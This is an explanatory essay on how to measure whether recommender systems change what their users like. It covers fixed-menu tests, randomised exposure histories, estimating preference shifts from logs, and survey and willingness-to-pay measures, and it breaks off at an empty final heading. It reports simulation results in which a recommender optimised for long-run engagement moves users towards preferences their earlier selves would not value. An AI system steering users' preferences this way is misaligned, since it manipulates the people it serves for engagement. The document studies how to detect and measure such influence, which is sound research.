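# Measuring whether recommender systems change their users' preferences

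## What a recommender does and what "preference" can mean

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders the items a person sees on a platform, such as videos on TikTok, posts on X, articles in a news app, or films on a streaming service. These platforms hold far more items than anyone could look through, so the recommender has to choose among them. On large platforms, it does this using statistical models that predict how each user will respond to each item. The models learn from records of what users did before, which depended in turn on what earlier versions of the models showed them. This feedback loop makes it hard to tell whether recommenders change what people like.

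Ines, a hypothetical user, installs a video app in March. In her first week, 5% of the videos she watches are about sport, and by early May 30% are. The app may have given her a taste for sport, which would be an induced preference change. Offered the same videos to choose from, she would now choose differently because of what the recommender showed her earlier. Or she may have liked sport all along but had no occasion to show it (a latent preference), and the recommender took a few weeks to detect it. This would be preference revelation. Her viewing record could look the same either way, and both explanations could be partly true.

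Platforms tend to describe recommenders as revealing users' preferences. YouTube tells video makers, under the heading "The algorithm follows the audience", that interests evolve naturally and the system adapts. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worry that recommenders may also change users' preferences. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them, so training a recommender for long-run engagement can reward it for moving users towards those preferences. They showed this in simulation, but wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on real platforms "has yet to be measured".

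Measuring preference change is useful to platforms because engagement figures don't capture it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well as long as the user stayed engaged. A regulator who wants to stop feeds from creating tastes needs evidence that this happens, and on which platforms. Researchers who study polarisation or news diets also need the measurement, since click counts alone cannot support a claim about influence.

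### The loop in five steps

Scoring millions of videos for every user would take too long, so the app first uses a quick filter to cut its catalogue down to a set of candidates. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of recommender methods, describes a common version in which the system represents each user and each item as a list of numbers and keeps the items whose numbers are similar enough to the user's. The filter lets some irrelevant items through to avoid losing relevant ones. Accounts that the user follows can also supply candidates. On X, one component is dedicated to holding recent posts from those accounts, according to PPC Land, a trade news site that described the platform's published code.

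Models then predict engagement with each candidate. TikTok says it predicts how likely a user is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip a video, among other actions, and combines these probabilities into one overall score. In March the app has a few days of Ines's history, little of it about sport, so it gives a football clip a low score.

The recommender then ranks the items, mostly by sorting their scores from high to low. TikTok also replaces top videos that are too similar (for example, two with the same sound) and applies rules such as including creators from the user's region. Ines's feed therefore reflects both predictions about her and decisions that have nothing to do with her.

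One evening a goal compilation appears in her feed, and she responds by watching it to the end. YouTube counts watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and answers to satisfaction surveys among its main signals, and says its system learns from over 80 billion such signals every day.

Lastly, the platform updates its models with the new responses. Simulations of the process copy this step directly. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) retrains the recommender at the end of every cycle on what its simulated users have just done. After the update, Ines's candidates for the next day include more sport, with higher scores, so she has more chances to watch it. The loop repeats for eight weeks.

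A platform's update step can misread users' tastes even when those tastes never change. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2018) models users who each arrive once, see a score for every item, pick the item with the highest sum of score and their own private liking, and then rate it. The item with the top score attracts many people who like it only moderately, while a low-scored item attracts only people who especially like it, so average ratings are biased in favor of the low-scored item. If the true quality gap between the two best items is small enough, the scores never converge to the true values however much data comes in, and a constant fraction of users keeps getting bad recommendations. The gap can still be fairly large. With 100 items and a one-in-fifty chance that a user has a special liking for any given one, the proof covers every gap below 0.86,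 on a scale where the special liking counts as 1. The model is deliberately crude, but it shows that this error can persist indefinitely, which is a reason not to treat the platform's internal estimate of Ines's preferences as a measurement of them.

### Exposure, choice and preference

Exposure means the items a user was shown, whether or not she clicked or watched. Choice is what she did with them. Preference is a comparative judgement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Logs record choices well, exposure less well and preferences not at all. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat a user's preferences as hidden and infer them from the list of items she saw, the item she picked and an assumption about how people pick, so a wrong assumption can give a wrong estimate of her preferences.

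*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examines how far declared preferences, clicks and recommendations can differ, using six months of logs from a mobile news app with 1,583 user profiles. Users' clicks matched the news categories they had said they wanted better than chance, but those categories covered only part of what they read most. The app's recommendation lists contained the article a user clicked 11.29% of the time, against 9.13% for a baseline that used the same day's pool of candidate articles. The difference is small, and many clicks came through headlines, category tabs, search or other routes. Even the exposure figures are approximate, because the logs record which lists the app generated but not which items appeared on the visible part of a screen or whether the list came before the click.

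The word "preference" has at least three senses in this literature, and a study of one may have little bearing on the others.

Economists often define preference by behaviour. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining it through choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, a person at least weakly prefers X to Y if she picks X from a set that also contains Y. This suits platform data, but only if the researcher knows what was in the set. Ines's growing sports viewing is not evidence that she prefers sport to cookery unless she was also offered cookery videos. A choice between two options can also depend on what else is in the set. The encyclopedia gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but would take it if there were also an orange, though she likes apples equally in both cases.

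Preference can also mean what people say they want, or say they value on reflection. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) tested how much this differs from behaviour. It asked Twitter users about roughly twenty tweets each, scored every answer as yes (1), indifferent (0) or no (−1), and built a timeline from the ten tweets with the highest scores. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, less partisan content and less hostility to the other side than the engagement-based one. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a similar divergence among young adults in the United States, though they built feeds for imagined people rather than for themselves. Neither sense is obviously the true one, because people misreport themselves in surveys and also click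 on things they would rather not have seen.

Political scientists usually study attitudes, such as how warmly a person feels towards a political party on a scale from 0 to 100. These attitudes are different from preferences about what to watch. Someone may come to like a party less and keep watching the same channels, or become keen on cycling videos with no change in her politics.

Most field studies of recommenders measure attitudes or engagement. Few measure tastes for content, meaning what people would pick from a set of items that the recommender did not choose. A finding that a feed left people's feelings about political parties unchanged is therefore no evidence about whether Ines's app led her to like sport. If a feed raised minutes watched, that may reflect only what the feed showed, without any change in users' tastes.

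### How behaviour can move while preferences stay put

The simplest reason is that the items on offer changed. Suppose Ines watches half the videos the app shows her, sport or otherwise, in both March and May. If the app raises sport from 5 to 30 of every 100 videos between those months, her sports viewing grows sixfold, though she is no more likely to watch any given sports clip.

Position has a similar effect. Users of *Paper Skygest* (2026), a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, liked and reposted posts at rates that depended strongly on how high the posts appeared. Few people scroll to the bottom of a feed, so lower posts are seen less. Some of the difference could also come from better posts being ranked higher, and only shuffling the order at random would separate the two explanations.

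Events outside the app also affect what Ines sees and what she looks for. During a tournament, sports accounts post more. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) starts from a feed with no personalisation, in which a user's chance of seeing a given account is that account's share of all posts. If sports accounts write 10 of every 100 posts and then double their output, their share goes from 10% to about 18%, and Ines sees more sport even though neither a recommender nor her own tastes caused the increase. A big match can also make her seek out clips she would ignore in an ordinary week. If she follows three footballers because a colleague mentioned them, their posts join her candidates from then on.

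A better-informed model is harder to spot, because its effect on viewing looks like a user's growing interest. Ines may be watching more sports because the app sent her dull clips in March and well-chosen ones in May, or she may be watching from habit. Economists use the term "state dependence" for the causal effect of past consumption on present choice, which is easy to confuse with a lasting taste that was there from the start.

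Whether new information changes a person's preferences depends on how preference is defined. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that much of what looks like changing taste, including fashion, addiction and the effects of advertising, comes from people with stable preferences responding to new information, prices or incomes. On their view, if Ines learns the offside rule from an explainer clip and starts to enjoy football, her tastes have not changed. But if someone offered her the same ten videos before and after the explainer, she would pick differently, so by the behavioural definition the app has changed her preference. Both descriptions are defensible. Researchers who want to distinguish changes in taste from the effects of new information have to measure what people know as well as what they pick.

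People also may not know what they like. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats consumption as the data from which a person learns her tastes, and shows that whether she succeeds depends on the pattern of her past exposure. If every football clip Ines sees has the same funny commentator, she cannot tell whether she enjoys the football or the jokes. Her choices may then vary in ways that psychologists tend to attribute to preferences made up on the spot, when she is only learning from poor data.

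### Random assignment, and how to read the size of an effect

Suppose the app's engineers want to know whether showing extra sport in March changes what people watch in May. Comparing users who saw a lot of sport with users who saw little would mislead them, since people who already liked sport probably saw more of it. Instead they use random assignment, in which a computer gives each user an equal chance of joining a treatment group, whose feed carries extra sport, or a control group, whose feed runs as usual. With enough users, the groups will be closely alike in age, taste and everything else, including things nobody recorded. Both groups also experience the same outside events, such as a cup final. If their viewing in May then differs by more than chance would explain, the extra sport caused the difference, provided that one group's treatment doesn't affect the other's feed, as it can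 when both share a model.

Say the treatment group watches 1.2 minutes more sport a day than the control group. Assigning users by another round of coin flips would have given a slightly different figure, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval around it, here perhaps 0.4 to 2.0 minutes. Over many repetitions of the experiment, intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect about 95 times in 100. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Had the interval run from −0.3 to 2.7, the engineers would have failed to show an effect, but they would not have shown that there is none, a distinction at the center of many disputes over "no effect" findings. A true effect of two minutes would also fit those data.

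Minutes of sports viewing and warmth towards a party are measured in different units, so to compare effects on them researchers divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people differ on it. For a bell-shaped outcome, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. If daily sports viewing has an SD of 12 minutes, a change of 1.2 minutes is an effect of 0.1 SD. On a 100-point party scale with an SD of 20, 0.1 SD is two points. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 54th percentile.

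Random assignment can establish that a treatment caused a difference but not how, and whether preferences changed is mostly a question of how. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a "sleep reminder" campaign on a large short-video platform. For a random group of users, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to get some rest. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase persisted for weeks after the campaign ended.

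Their explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and so collected few responses that could have corrected this. The campaign forced the videos into the feed, users responded, and the next update shifted the feed towards related material. On this account, the campaign improved the model's estimates of users' tastes without changing the tastes themselves. The changes in the mix of content after the campaign fit this explanation, as do the differences between users who had previously seen a lot of such content and those who had seen little. But a week of celebrity videos may also have made some viewers fonder of celebrities, and usage data from two live feeds that now differed cannot rule that out. Testing this would require offering both groups the same videos, chosen without the recommender, and seeing whether their choices still differed.

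## State the quantity to be estimated

It helps to write down exactly what a comparison of two groups offered the same videos would estimate. Let Pₜ stand for a user's preferences in week t, Eₜ for her exposure that week, Cₜ for her choices, and Rₜ for the recommender's estimate of her, including the history it keeps. The platform has records of all of these except Pₜ.

In the loop, P and E affect C, E and C affect R, and R affects the next week's E. Her preferences next week depend on her preferences now and on her life outside the app. The dispute is whether they also depend on Eₜ.

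If they do, exposure in March can affect clicks in May by two routes. The first runs through the user, where E changes P and P changes C. The second runs through the software, where E changes R, R changes the later feed, and the later feed changes C while P stays the same. Clicks in May, like anything else measured on a live feed, reflect the combined effect of both routes.

An app that predicts a user's tastes well may still have changed them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a recommender that treats tastes as fixed while its users' tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions, the recommender changes those tastes and still ends up with a correct estimate of them. The analysis is mathematical and uses no data on real users, so it shows only that R can be accurate even when the recommender has influenced P.

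### Three ways for sport to reach half of a user's clicks

Omar, another hypothetical user, gets 1,000 videos from the app in March and 1,000 in May. In March, 200 of them are about sport. He clicks on 10% of the sports videos and 10% of the others, which makes 20 sports clicks and 80 other clicks, so 20% of his clicks are on sport. In May, 50% of his clicks are on sport. Each of the following three histories would produce this change.

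(a) The app showed him more sport. In May, 500 of the 1,000 videos were about sport, and he still clicked on 10% of everything.

(b) His taste changed. The app again showed him 200 sports videos of the same kinds as before, but he was now four times as likely to click on a sports video as on any other video (40% versus 10%).

(c) The app chose better sports videos for him. Omar has always liked cycling. He clicks on 55% of cycling videos and 5% of other sports videos in both March and May. In March only 20 of his 200 sports videos were about cycling, and he clicked on 11 of those and 9 of the other 180. By May the app had adjusted to his clicks, and 140 of the 200 were about cycling. He clicked on 77 of those and 3 of the other 60.

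| | Sports videos shown | Sports clicks | Other clicks | Sport's share of clicks | Expected share on a fixed menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| May (a): more sport shown | 500 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 20% |
| May (b): changed taste | 200 | 80 | 80 | 50% | 50% |
| May (c): better matching | 200 | 80 | 80 | 50% | 20% |

In a record of clicks alone, sport's share is the same in all three cases. Data that cover only what people interacted with also don't distinguish an item the user disliked from one she never saw, as *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes.

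Impression logs, which list what the app showed, supply that missing information and identify (a). The odds that a click is on sport equal the odds that a video shown is about sport, multiplied by the ratio of the user's click rate on sport to their click rate on other videos. Omar's click odds rose fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. The whole rise comes from exposure in (a) and from his click rates in (b). A mixture of the two could produce the same rise: if a third of the videos shown had been about sport and he had been twice as likely to click on them as on other videos, sport would also have had half his clicks.

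The logs don't separate (b) from (c), because both cases show 200 sports videos and 80 clicks. Labelling each video by sport would reveal the move to cycling in this example, but the recommender might instead be matching on the commentator, length or editing style. The lists of numbers it uses to represent videos need not correspond to any label a researcher would think of. Each new set of labels accounts only for the matching that those labels capture.

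More data of the same kind may not help. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved this for a related problem, in which an observer sees only a person's choices and tries to work out whether she is biased. The person repeatedly picks among options that succeed at different rates, and learns from the results as she perceives them. Suppose she notices 90% of successes and mistakes 10% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds 80% of the time then seems to her to succeed 74% of the time, and she behaves exactly like an unbiased person in a world where the true rate is 74%. However long the observer watches, he can only guess whether she is biased. For a different bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe, he can find out by making her chosen option fail many times in a row and seeing whether she gives it up. The theorem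 isn't about recommenders, and its observer doesn't see whether each choice succeeded, so it applies here only by analogy. Still, Omar's problem is similar, since a change in the person and a change in her surroundings leave identical records.

The intervention that works for Omar is a fixed menu. In March and again in May, a researcher offers him the same 100 videos, or an equivalent set. Twenty are about sport, including 2 about cycling. In March he should click on about 2 sports videos and 8 others. If his taste changed as in (b), he should click on about 8 sports videos and 8 others in May. If the app only showed him more sport or better sport, he should again click on about 2 sports videos and 8 others.

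The score depends on what is in the menu. If 14 of the 20 sports videos had been about cycling, Omar would have given sport half his clicks in March too. A single score therefore means little, and the researcher has to compare people or dates using the same menu. The menu also has to include any kind of item whose appeal might have changed. If eight weeks of the app gave Omar a taste for darts, the researcher couldn't detect it with a menu that had no darts videos.

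### Randomised histories, one menu

A fixed menu can show that Omar's choices changed between March and May, but not that the app caused the change, because tastes also change for other reasons. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), which used shoppers' purchase records, found that food preferences in spring differed notably from those in autumn and winter. The researcher therefore needs a comparison group that lived through the same weeks with a different feed, and must assign people to the feeds at random so that the groups are alike at the start.

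Write Y(h, m) for the share of sport that a user would pick from menu m after exposure history h. The quantity to estimate, or estimand, is the average across users of

Y(A, m) − Y(B, m),

where A and B are two exposure histories, such as eight weeks of the app's usual feed and eight weeks of some other feed. No user can live through both, but randomly assigned groups allow the researcher to estimate the average difference. The menu m is the same on both sides, so it cannot produce the gap.

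Comparing the two groups on their live feeds gives something else. Call those feeds m_A and m_B. Then

Y(A, m_A) − Y(B, m_B) = [Y(A, m_B) − Y(B, m_B)] + [Y(A, m_A) − Y(A, m_B)].

The first bracket is the difference between the users with the feed held fixed, and the second is the difference between the feeds with the users held fixed. An ordinary platform experiment estimates their sum, so a 30-point rise in sports viewing could come entirely from the second bracket, as it would if everyone were like Omar in case (c).

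Ending the treatment doesn't remove the second bracket. If both groups go back to the same recommender on the last day, as in post-period experiments, the software is identical but R still differs, because it contains eight weeks of different behaviour. The feeds therefore differ too. Luo and colleagues attribute the weeks of extra use that followed their sleep campaign to this kind of memory. The accounts that users followed during the treatment also carry over.

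The researcher can reset the recommender's memory or bypass it. To reset it, the researcher wipes both groups' histories so that the recommender starts from the same estimate of everyone. This works only for the first few videos, because the recommender learns again from each click. Any small difference between the groups then changes what it shows them next, and the second bracket reappears. Bypassing the memory avoids this problem, because someone other than the recommender picks one menu for everybody.

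The menu should contain only videos that neither group has seen, so that the test doesn't pick up boredom with particular clips or knowledge of them. Their order should be the same for everyone or shuffled at random, and they should carry no "recommended for you" label, since the label itself can change choices. Taking the test can also change people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak. If both groups take the same tests, most of this effect should cancel out of the difference between them, though researchers concerned about it can skip the March test for a random half of each group.

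### Compared with what, and for how long

The estimand compares two histories, one under the recommender system and one under a baseline, but people who talk about "the effect of the algorithm" usually name only the first. Kanwal and Tran define influence at time t as the distance between the average preferences that people would have under the system and under a stated baseline. They leave the choice of baseline open, so it might be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, they suggest measuring the distance between the choices people make "in a fixed decision context", which is the same logic as the fixed menu.

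The size of a recommender's effect depends on the baseline. In an invented example, a researcher runs five groups for eight weeks and then offers everyone the same menu. People pick sport 31% of the time if they had the current recommender, 30% if they had last year's version, 27% if they had a chronological feed, 25% if they stayed off the app and 22% if they had a feed of randomly drawn videos. The current recommender's effect on the taste for sport can correctly be given as 1, 4, 6 or 9 percentage points, depending on which other group is the baseline.

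These comparisons measure different effects. Comparing the recommender with last year's version gives the effect of an update, which a platform usually wants to know before launching one. If both versions push sport equally hard, the result will be near zero whether or not recommenders shape tastes. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first, removes the ranking but keeps the list of accounts, some of which people may follow because of earlier recommendations. It also favours accounts that post often. Staying off the platform removes friends' posts, notifications and adverts as well as the recommender, and adds whatever people do instead, such as watching football on television.

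A random feed comes closest to having no recommender, and Carroll and colleagues use it that way. But a random feed also influences users. If a fifth of all uploads are about sport, the random group gets eight weeks of one-fifth sport, which may be far more or far less than they would have chosen. I think the random and chronological feeds are the more informative baselines for testing the claim that recommenders create tastes, and the best studies would include both.

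Specifying duration requires two numbers, the length of the exposure and the delay between its end and the test. Someone who has watched football constantly for a week may avoid it the next day and seek it out a month later, so the sign of the effect can depend on the delay. An effect of zero after one week is also very little evidence about the effect after two years. Kanwal and Tran propose separate limits on the total shift and on the shift per step, because the same total can happen gradually or all at once.

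A claim with all these parts might be that eight weeks of the current recommender, compared with a chronological feed, raised the share of sport in users' picks from the same 100 unseen videos by four percentage points, measured one week after the treatment ended. If a claim leaves out any of these parts, two studies can disagree about it without either being wrong.

### Learning, information and habit

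A gap on the fixed menu means that the users differ, but in at least three cases people will disagree about whether they differ in their preferences.

The first is learning that one likes something. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose true tastes never change and whose choices follow her current estimates of them. Some mixes of exposure stop those estimates from improving. Say she thinks football is worth 3 to her and cookery 1, when both are worth 2. If she only sees videos that combine the two, she expects 4 and gets 4, so on average nothing prompts her to correct either estimate. If she saw videos of football alone, she would get 2 instead of the 3 she expected and learn that she had overestimated it.

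Two such consumers with identical true tastes will choose differently from the same menu if they have seen different feeds. That counts here as an induced preference change, though an economist who reserves "preference" for true tastes would call it discovery. A study can partly separate the two by showing the control group a little of the content, say five cycling videos, just before the menu. If the gap between the groups' choices closes, the treated group's eight weeks of exposure mostly taught them something that five videos could teach. If the gap remains, the longer exposure did something more.

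The second case is gaining information about particular items, for which there is good field evidence. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't host them. For each of over 1,000 users, the researchers took the 750 films that the site would have ranked highest and split them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group. Films in the second appeared only in surveys that asked users what they expected of each film, so users considered these films without getting a recommendation. The third group was a control.

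Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the control films. Bringing a film to their attention without recommending it raised this by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised it by 1.8. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation also made them less unsure and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. A large part of a recommender's effect on choices may therefore come from giving people information, so the test menu should leave out labels and familiar items. Even then, a study has to ask about beliefs, because the researchers found that watching a film also taught people about similar films.

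Habit is the third. After two months of sport, Omar may open sports videos without much thought, and his choices from the menu will look like preference. A researcher can repeat the menu after one week, one month and three months to see whether the gap fades. This helps, but it is only weak evidence, because some tastes fade and some habits last for years. Economists who follow Stigler and Becker would not call a habit a change of taste.

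A study has to say which of these three arguments its design can address, though I don't think it has to settle them before it starts. A fixed menu alone addresses none of them.

### Estimating the shift from logs

Randomising users' recommendation histories takes months, and no one should run a recommender on real people to find out how badly it manipulates them. Carroll and colleagues therefore proposed estimating the shift in preferences before deployment, using records of what users saw and chose under earlier recommenders.

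Their method represents a user's preferences u and an item x as lists of numbers, and the item's value to the user as the dot product u·x. It assumes that the probability of the user picking an item from a list of items is proportional to exp(β u·x), where β measures how consistently she picks what she values most. If one item is worth 1 more than another and β is 1, she picks it about 2.7 times as often.

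Given that assumption, they train a model on past lists and choices. At each step the model outputs a probability distribution over the user's current preferences, the choice formula turns this into predicted choices, and training adjusts the model until the predictions match what users did. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they use it to generate a list, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat. They run this simulation many times and average the results to estimate how preferences would change. A variant infers a user's initial preferences from later behaviour, then simulates what would have happened with a different recommender from the start.

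To flag bad shifts, they again have to choose a baseline. They use both the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed with a random feed, which they call "natural preference shifts". A recommender scores well if the items a user chose under it would also have been valuable to her under the baseline preferences.

The tests used simulated users. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, from 0° to 360°, and users start near 130°. They tend to adopt preferences they expect their feed to satisfy. They also choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and most consistently near 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving their preferences toward either angle. One recommender maximised engagement at the next step only ("myopic"), and another maximised it over the long run. A third maximised long-run engagement with the two baseline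 scores added to its objective. The scores below are totals over a simulated history, averaged across 1,000 histories.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, as estimated by the learned model | 5.58 | 1.28 | 2.05 |
| Long-run, with baseline scores in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

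The long-run recommender got the most engagement and moved users to things their earlier selves would not have valued. Adding the baseline scores largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The version with these scores did well in the last two columns partly because it was optimising for those measures.

I'd look most closely at the third row. The true preferences are known in a simulation, so one can check the learned model against them, and it was much too optimistic about the recommender that shifted people most. The model estimated a positive value under random-feed preferences, where the true value was negative. It still ranked this recommender below the one with baseline scores in its objective, and Carroll and colleagues stress that the ordering held. A correct ordering might be enough for a platform choosing between two candidates, but a regulator asking how far a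 recommender shifts tastes would get the wrong answer.

These results don't validate the method on real users, as the paper acknowledges. The simulated users' preferences change because the researchers wrote an equation that changes them and chose settings in which a long-run recommender would benefit from shifting them. The results show that the method can recover much of what is going on if people work roughly like the simulated users.

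The estimates depend heavily on the choice assumption. Carroll and colleagues argue that some such assumption is close to unavoidable, and they acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can imply exactly the same choices. In the formula above, only the product of β and u matters, so a user with mild preferences who chooses consistently is indistinguishable from one with strong preferences who chooses erratically, unless other information determines β or u. When they gave the estimator the wrong values of β, its estimates were still fairly accurate, but the simulated users and the estimator shared the same general formula. The simulated users always pick exactly one item from the list, while real users sometimes skip everything, click by accident, or watch what a friend sent them.

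The simulated training data also made prediction easier than real logs would. Half of the simulated histories came from a policy that showed the random feed's mix of content 80% of the time, so the model was trained on many histories very close to the "natural" baseline it later had to predict. Real logs come mostly from recommenders designed to hold people's attention. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) warns that a user model trained on logs can overfit to the recommenders that generated them, and argues that its predictions should be more reliable for new recommenders that resemble the old ones. Carroll's method depends on a random feed as its baseline, and a random feed is very different from a modern engagement-trained recommender.

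Predicting clicks on the live feed more accurately wouldn't fix this, because cases (b) and (c) predict the same clicks. A real test would use the model to forecast the gap between two randomised groups on a fixed menu, and then run the experiment. If the forecasts were accurate across several recommenders and baselines, platforms could start to trust the method where experiments are too slow or too risky.

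## Choose surveys, behavioural tests and sample size

Researchers running such an experiment have to decide beforehand how to measure users at the end and how many to recruit. These decisions depend on each other, because a noisier measurement requires more users to detect the same effect.

### Questions about attitudes

Most experiments on feeds and politics use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate their feelings about a party or its voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The usual measure of affective polarization is a person's warmth towards their own party minus their warmth towards the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to test five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. The difference averaged 40 points in its sample, with an SD of 35.

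The thermometer measures an attitude, not a taste for content. It's also noisy, since people's answers vary somewhat from week to week for no particular reason. Feelings about parties build up over many years. Stray and colleagues put the long-run rise in the American gap at about 0.6 points a year (less than 0.02 SD), so a feed that runs for a few weeks has little time to change that gap.

A person's understanding of the scale can also change. Suppose Omar spends two months reading furious posts about the other party. His own feelings haven't changed, but he now associates "cold" with the hatred he has seen online, so he answers 45 instead of 35. A researcher can check for this by asking everyone to rate the feelings of the same imaginary person, described in a few lines. If the two groups rate that person differently, they are using the scale differently.

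Agree-or-disagree statements and other attitude scales have similar weaknesses and fewer answer options. Stray and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how comfortable they were having friends from each party, so a move from a weak 5 to a strong 5 wouldn't be recorded.

Policy-priority questions ask which issues matter most, such as crime, immigration or health care. The answers probably change faster than feelings about parties, because a feed full of crime stories makes crime easy to think of. A person may therefore name crime because it came to mind first, without being any more willing to give up health spending to reduce it. Asking again a month after the feeds return to normal helps to distinguish this effect from a real change in priorities.

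Participants may guess the study's aim from any of these questions. For example, someone who installs a university's browser extension and is then asked to rate her political opponents can work out what the researchers hope to find.

### Questions about posts

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide to running feed experiments through browser extensions, recommends one-question surveys inside the feed for effects too brief for a later survey to catch. Its example questions, "Are you interested in this post?" and "How does this post make you feel?", measure a stated preference or a mood at that moment. The posts just above the question influence the answer, and these posts differ between the experimental groups by design, so a difference in answers may reflect the feeds and not any lasting difference between the users.

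In-feed questions also get few answers. Stray and colleagues put one question a week into participants' feeds and found no significant effects. For warmth towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 10, the estimate was −0.47 with a standard error of 0.46. (A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary between repetitions of the study, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.) If the table uses the question's own units, the interval runs from −1.4 to 0.4, or from −14 to 4 points on a hundred-point thermometer. With the full surveys, they found an effect of 1.5 points on the polarization gap, which is far too small for the in-feed question to detect.

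Researchers can also ask people to rate individual posts, as platforms do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* recounts a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms use predictions of users' answers to such questions in ranking, and that this can improve retention.

The study compared users' ratings of tweets with what Twitter's engagement algorithm chose. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. Each installed an extension that copied the first ten tweets the algorithm had ready while an overlay hid them from the user. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. On average, the two lists shared 2.35 tweets. Users then rated all the tweets in shuffled order and said for each whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

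Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 SD above the chronological ones, and its political tweets 0.18 SD below. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so time spent and survey ratings can lead to different conclusions about what people prefer. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD).

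This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, but no evidence that either changed, because each rating describes a user's wishes on one day. The survey took about half an hour and covered every tweet, including ones people would normally scroll past, so tiredness may have affected the answers. Some participants may also have said they didn't want angry tweets because that seemed the respectable answer.

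Ratings don't necessarily favour gentler content either. In the timeline the researchers built from the highest-rated tweets, hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the question is worded. Users in this study also said how each political tweet made them feel about the other side, and the algorithm's tweets made them feel 0.17 SD worse. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, answers to the full surveys, which asked about general feelings, changed by about 0.03 SD. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first measures an immediate reaction to a tweet, in units of the spread of people's average reactions, while the second measures an attitude that has to last until the next survey.

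Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to express those people's values (an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 means identical order). What the algorithm promoted from those accounts was slightly negatively correlated with users' values (−0.15). In a replication, this second correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

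Their data also suggest that different kinds of engagement measure different things. Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, while replies hardly matched them at all, and among Democrats the correlation for replies was negative. People seem to reply partly to argue. This evidence is thin, with 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and the researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test. Even so, a study that counts replies as signs of liking will probably mismeasure preferences.

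### Choices and prices

A fixed menu measures preference in the behavioural sense and is the only instrument here that directly measures tastes for content. The menu may omit the relevant kind of video. Its other main weakness is noise, because each person makes only a few picks. Picks without consequences can also become another way of stating an opinion. Users have a reason to choose what they want to see if they know they will have to watch one of the videos they pick.

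Researchers can also ask how much money people would need to give up a feed. Suppose Ines says she would give hers up for four weeks in return for £30. The researcher then draws an offer at random. If it is £30 or more, Ines gets the offered sum and loses the feed for those weeks. If not, she keeps the feed and gets nothing. Her best answer is the true one, because overstating her price could only make her miss an offer she would have liked, and understating it could only make her give up the feed for too little.

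The price measures how much she values access to the whole feed, which is a behavioural preference but not a taste for anything in particular. It can rise because the recommender got better at serving a taste she already had, because her friends joined, or because her habit of using the feed got stronger. Richer people tend to ask for more, and a few very high answers can dominate an average. Groups that had different feeds are also valuing different things, unless the researcher asks both about the same feed.

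### How many users

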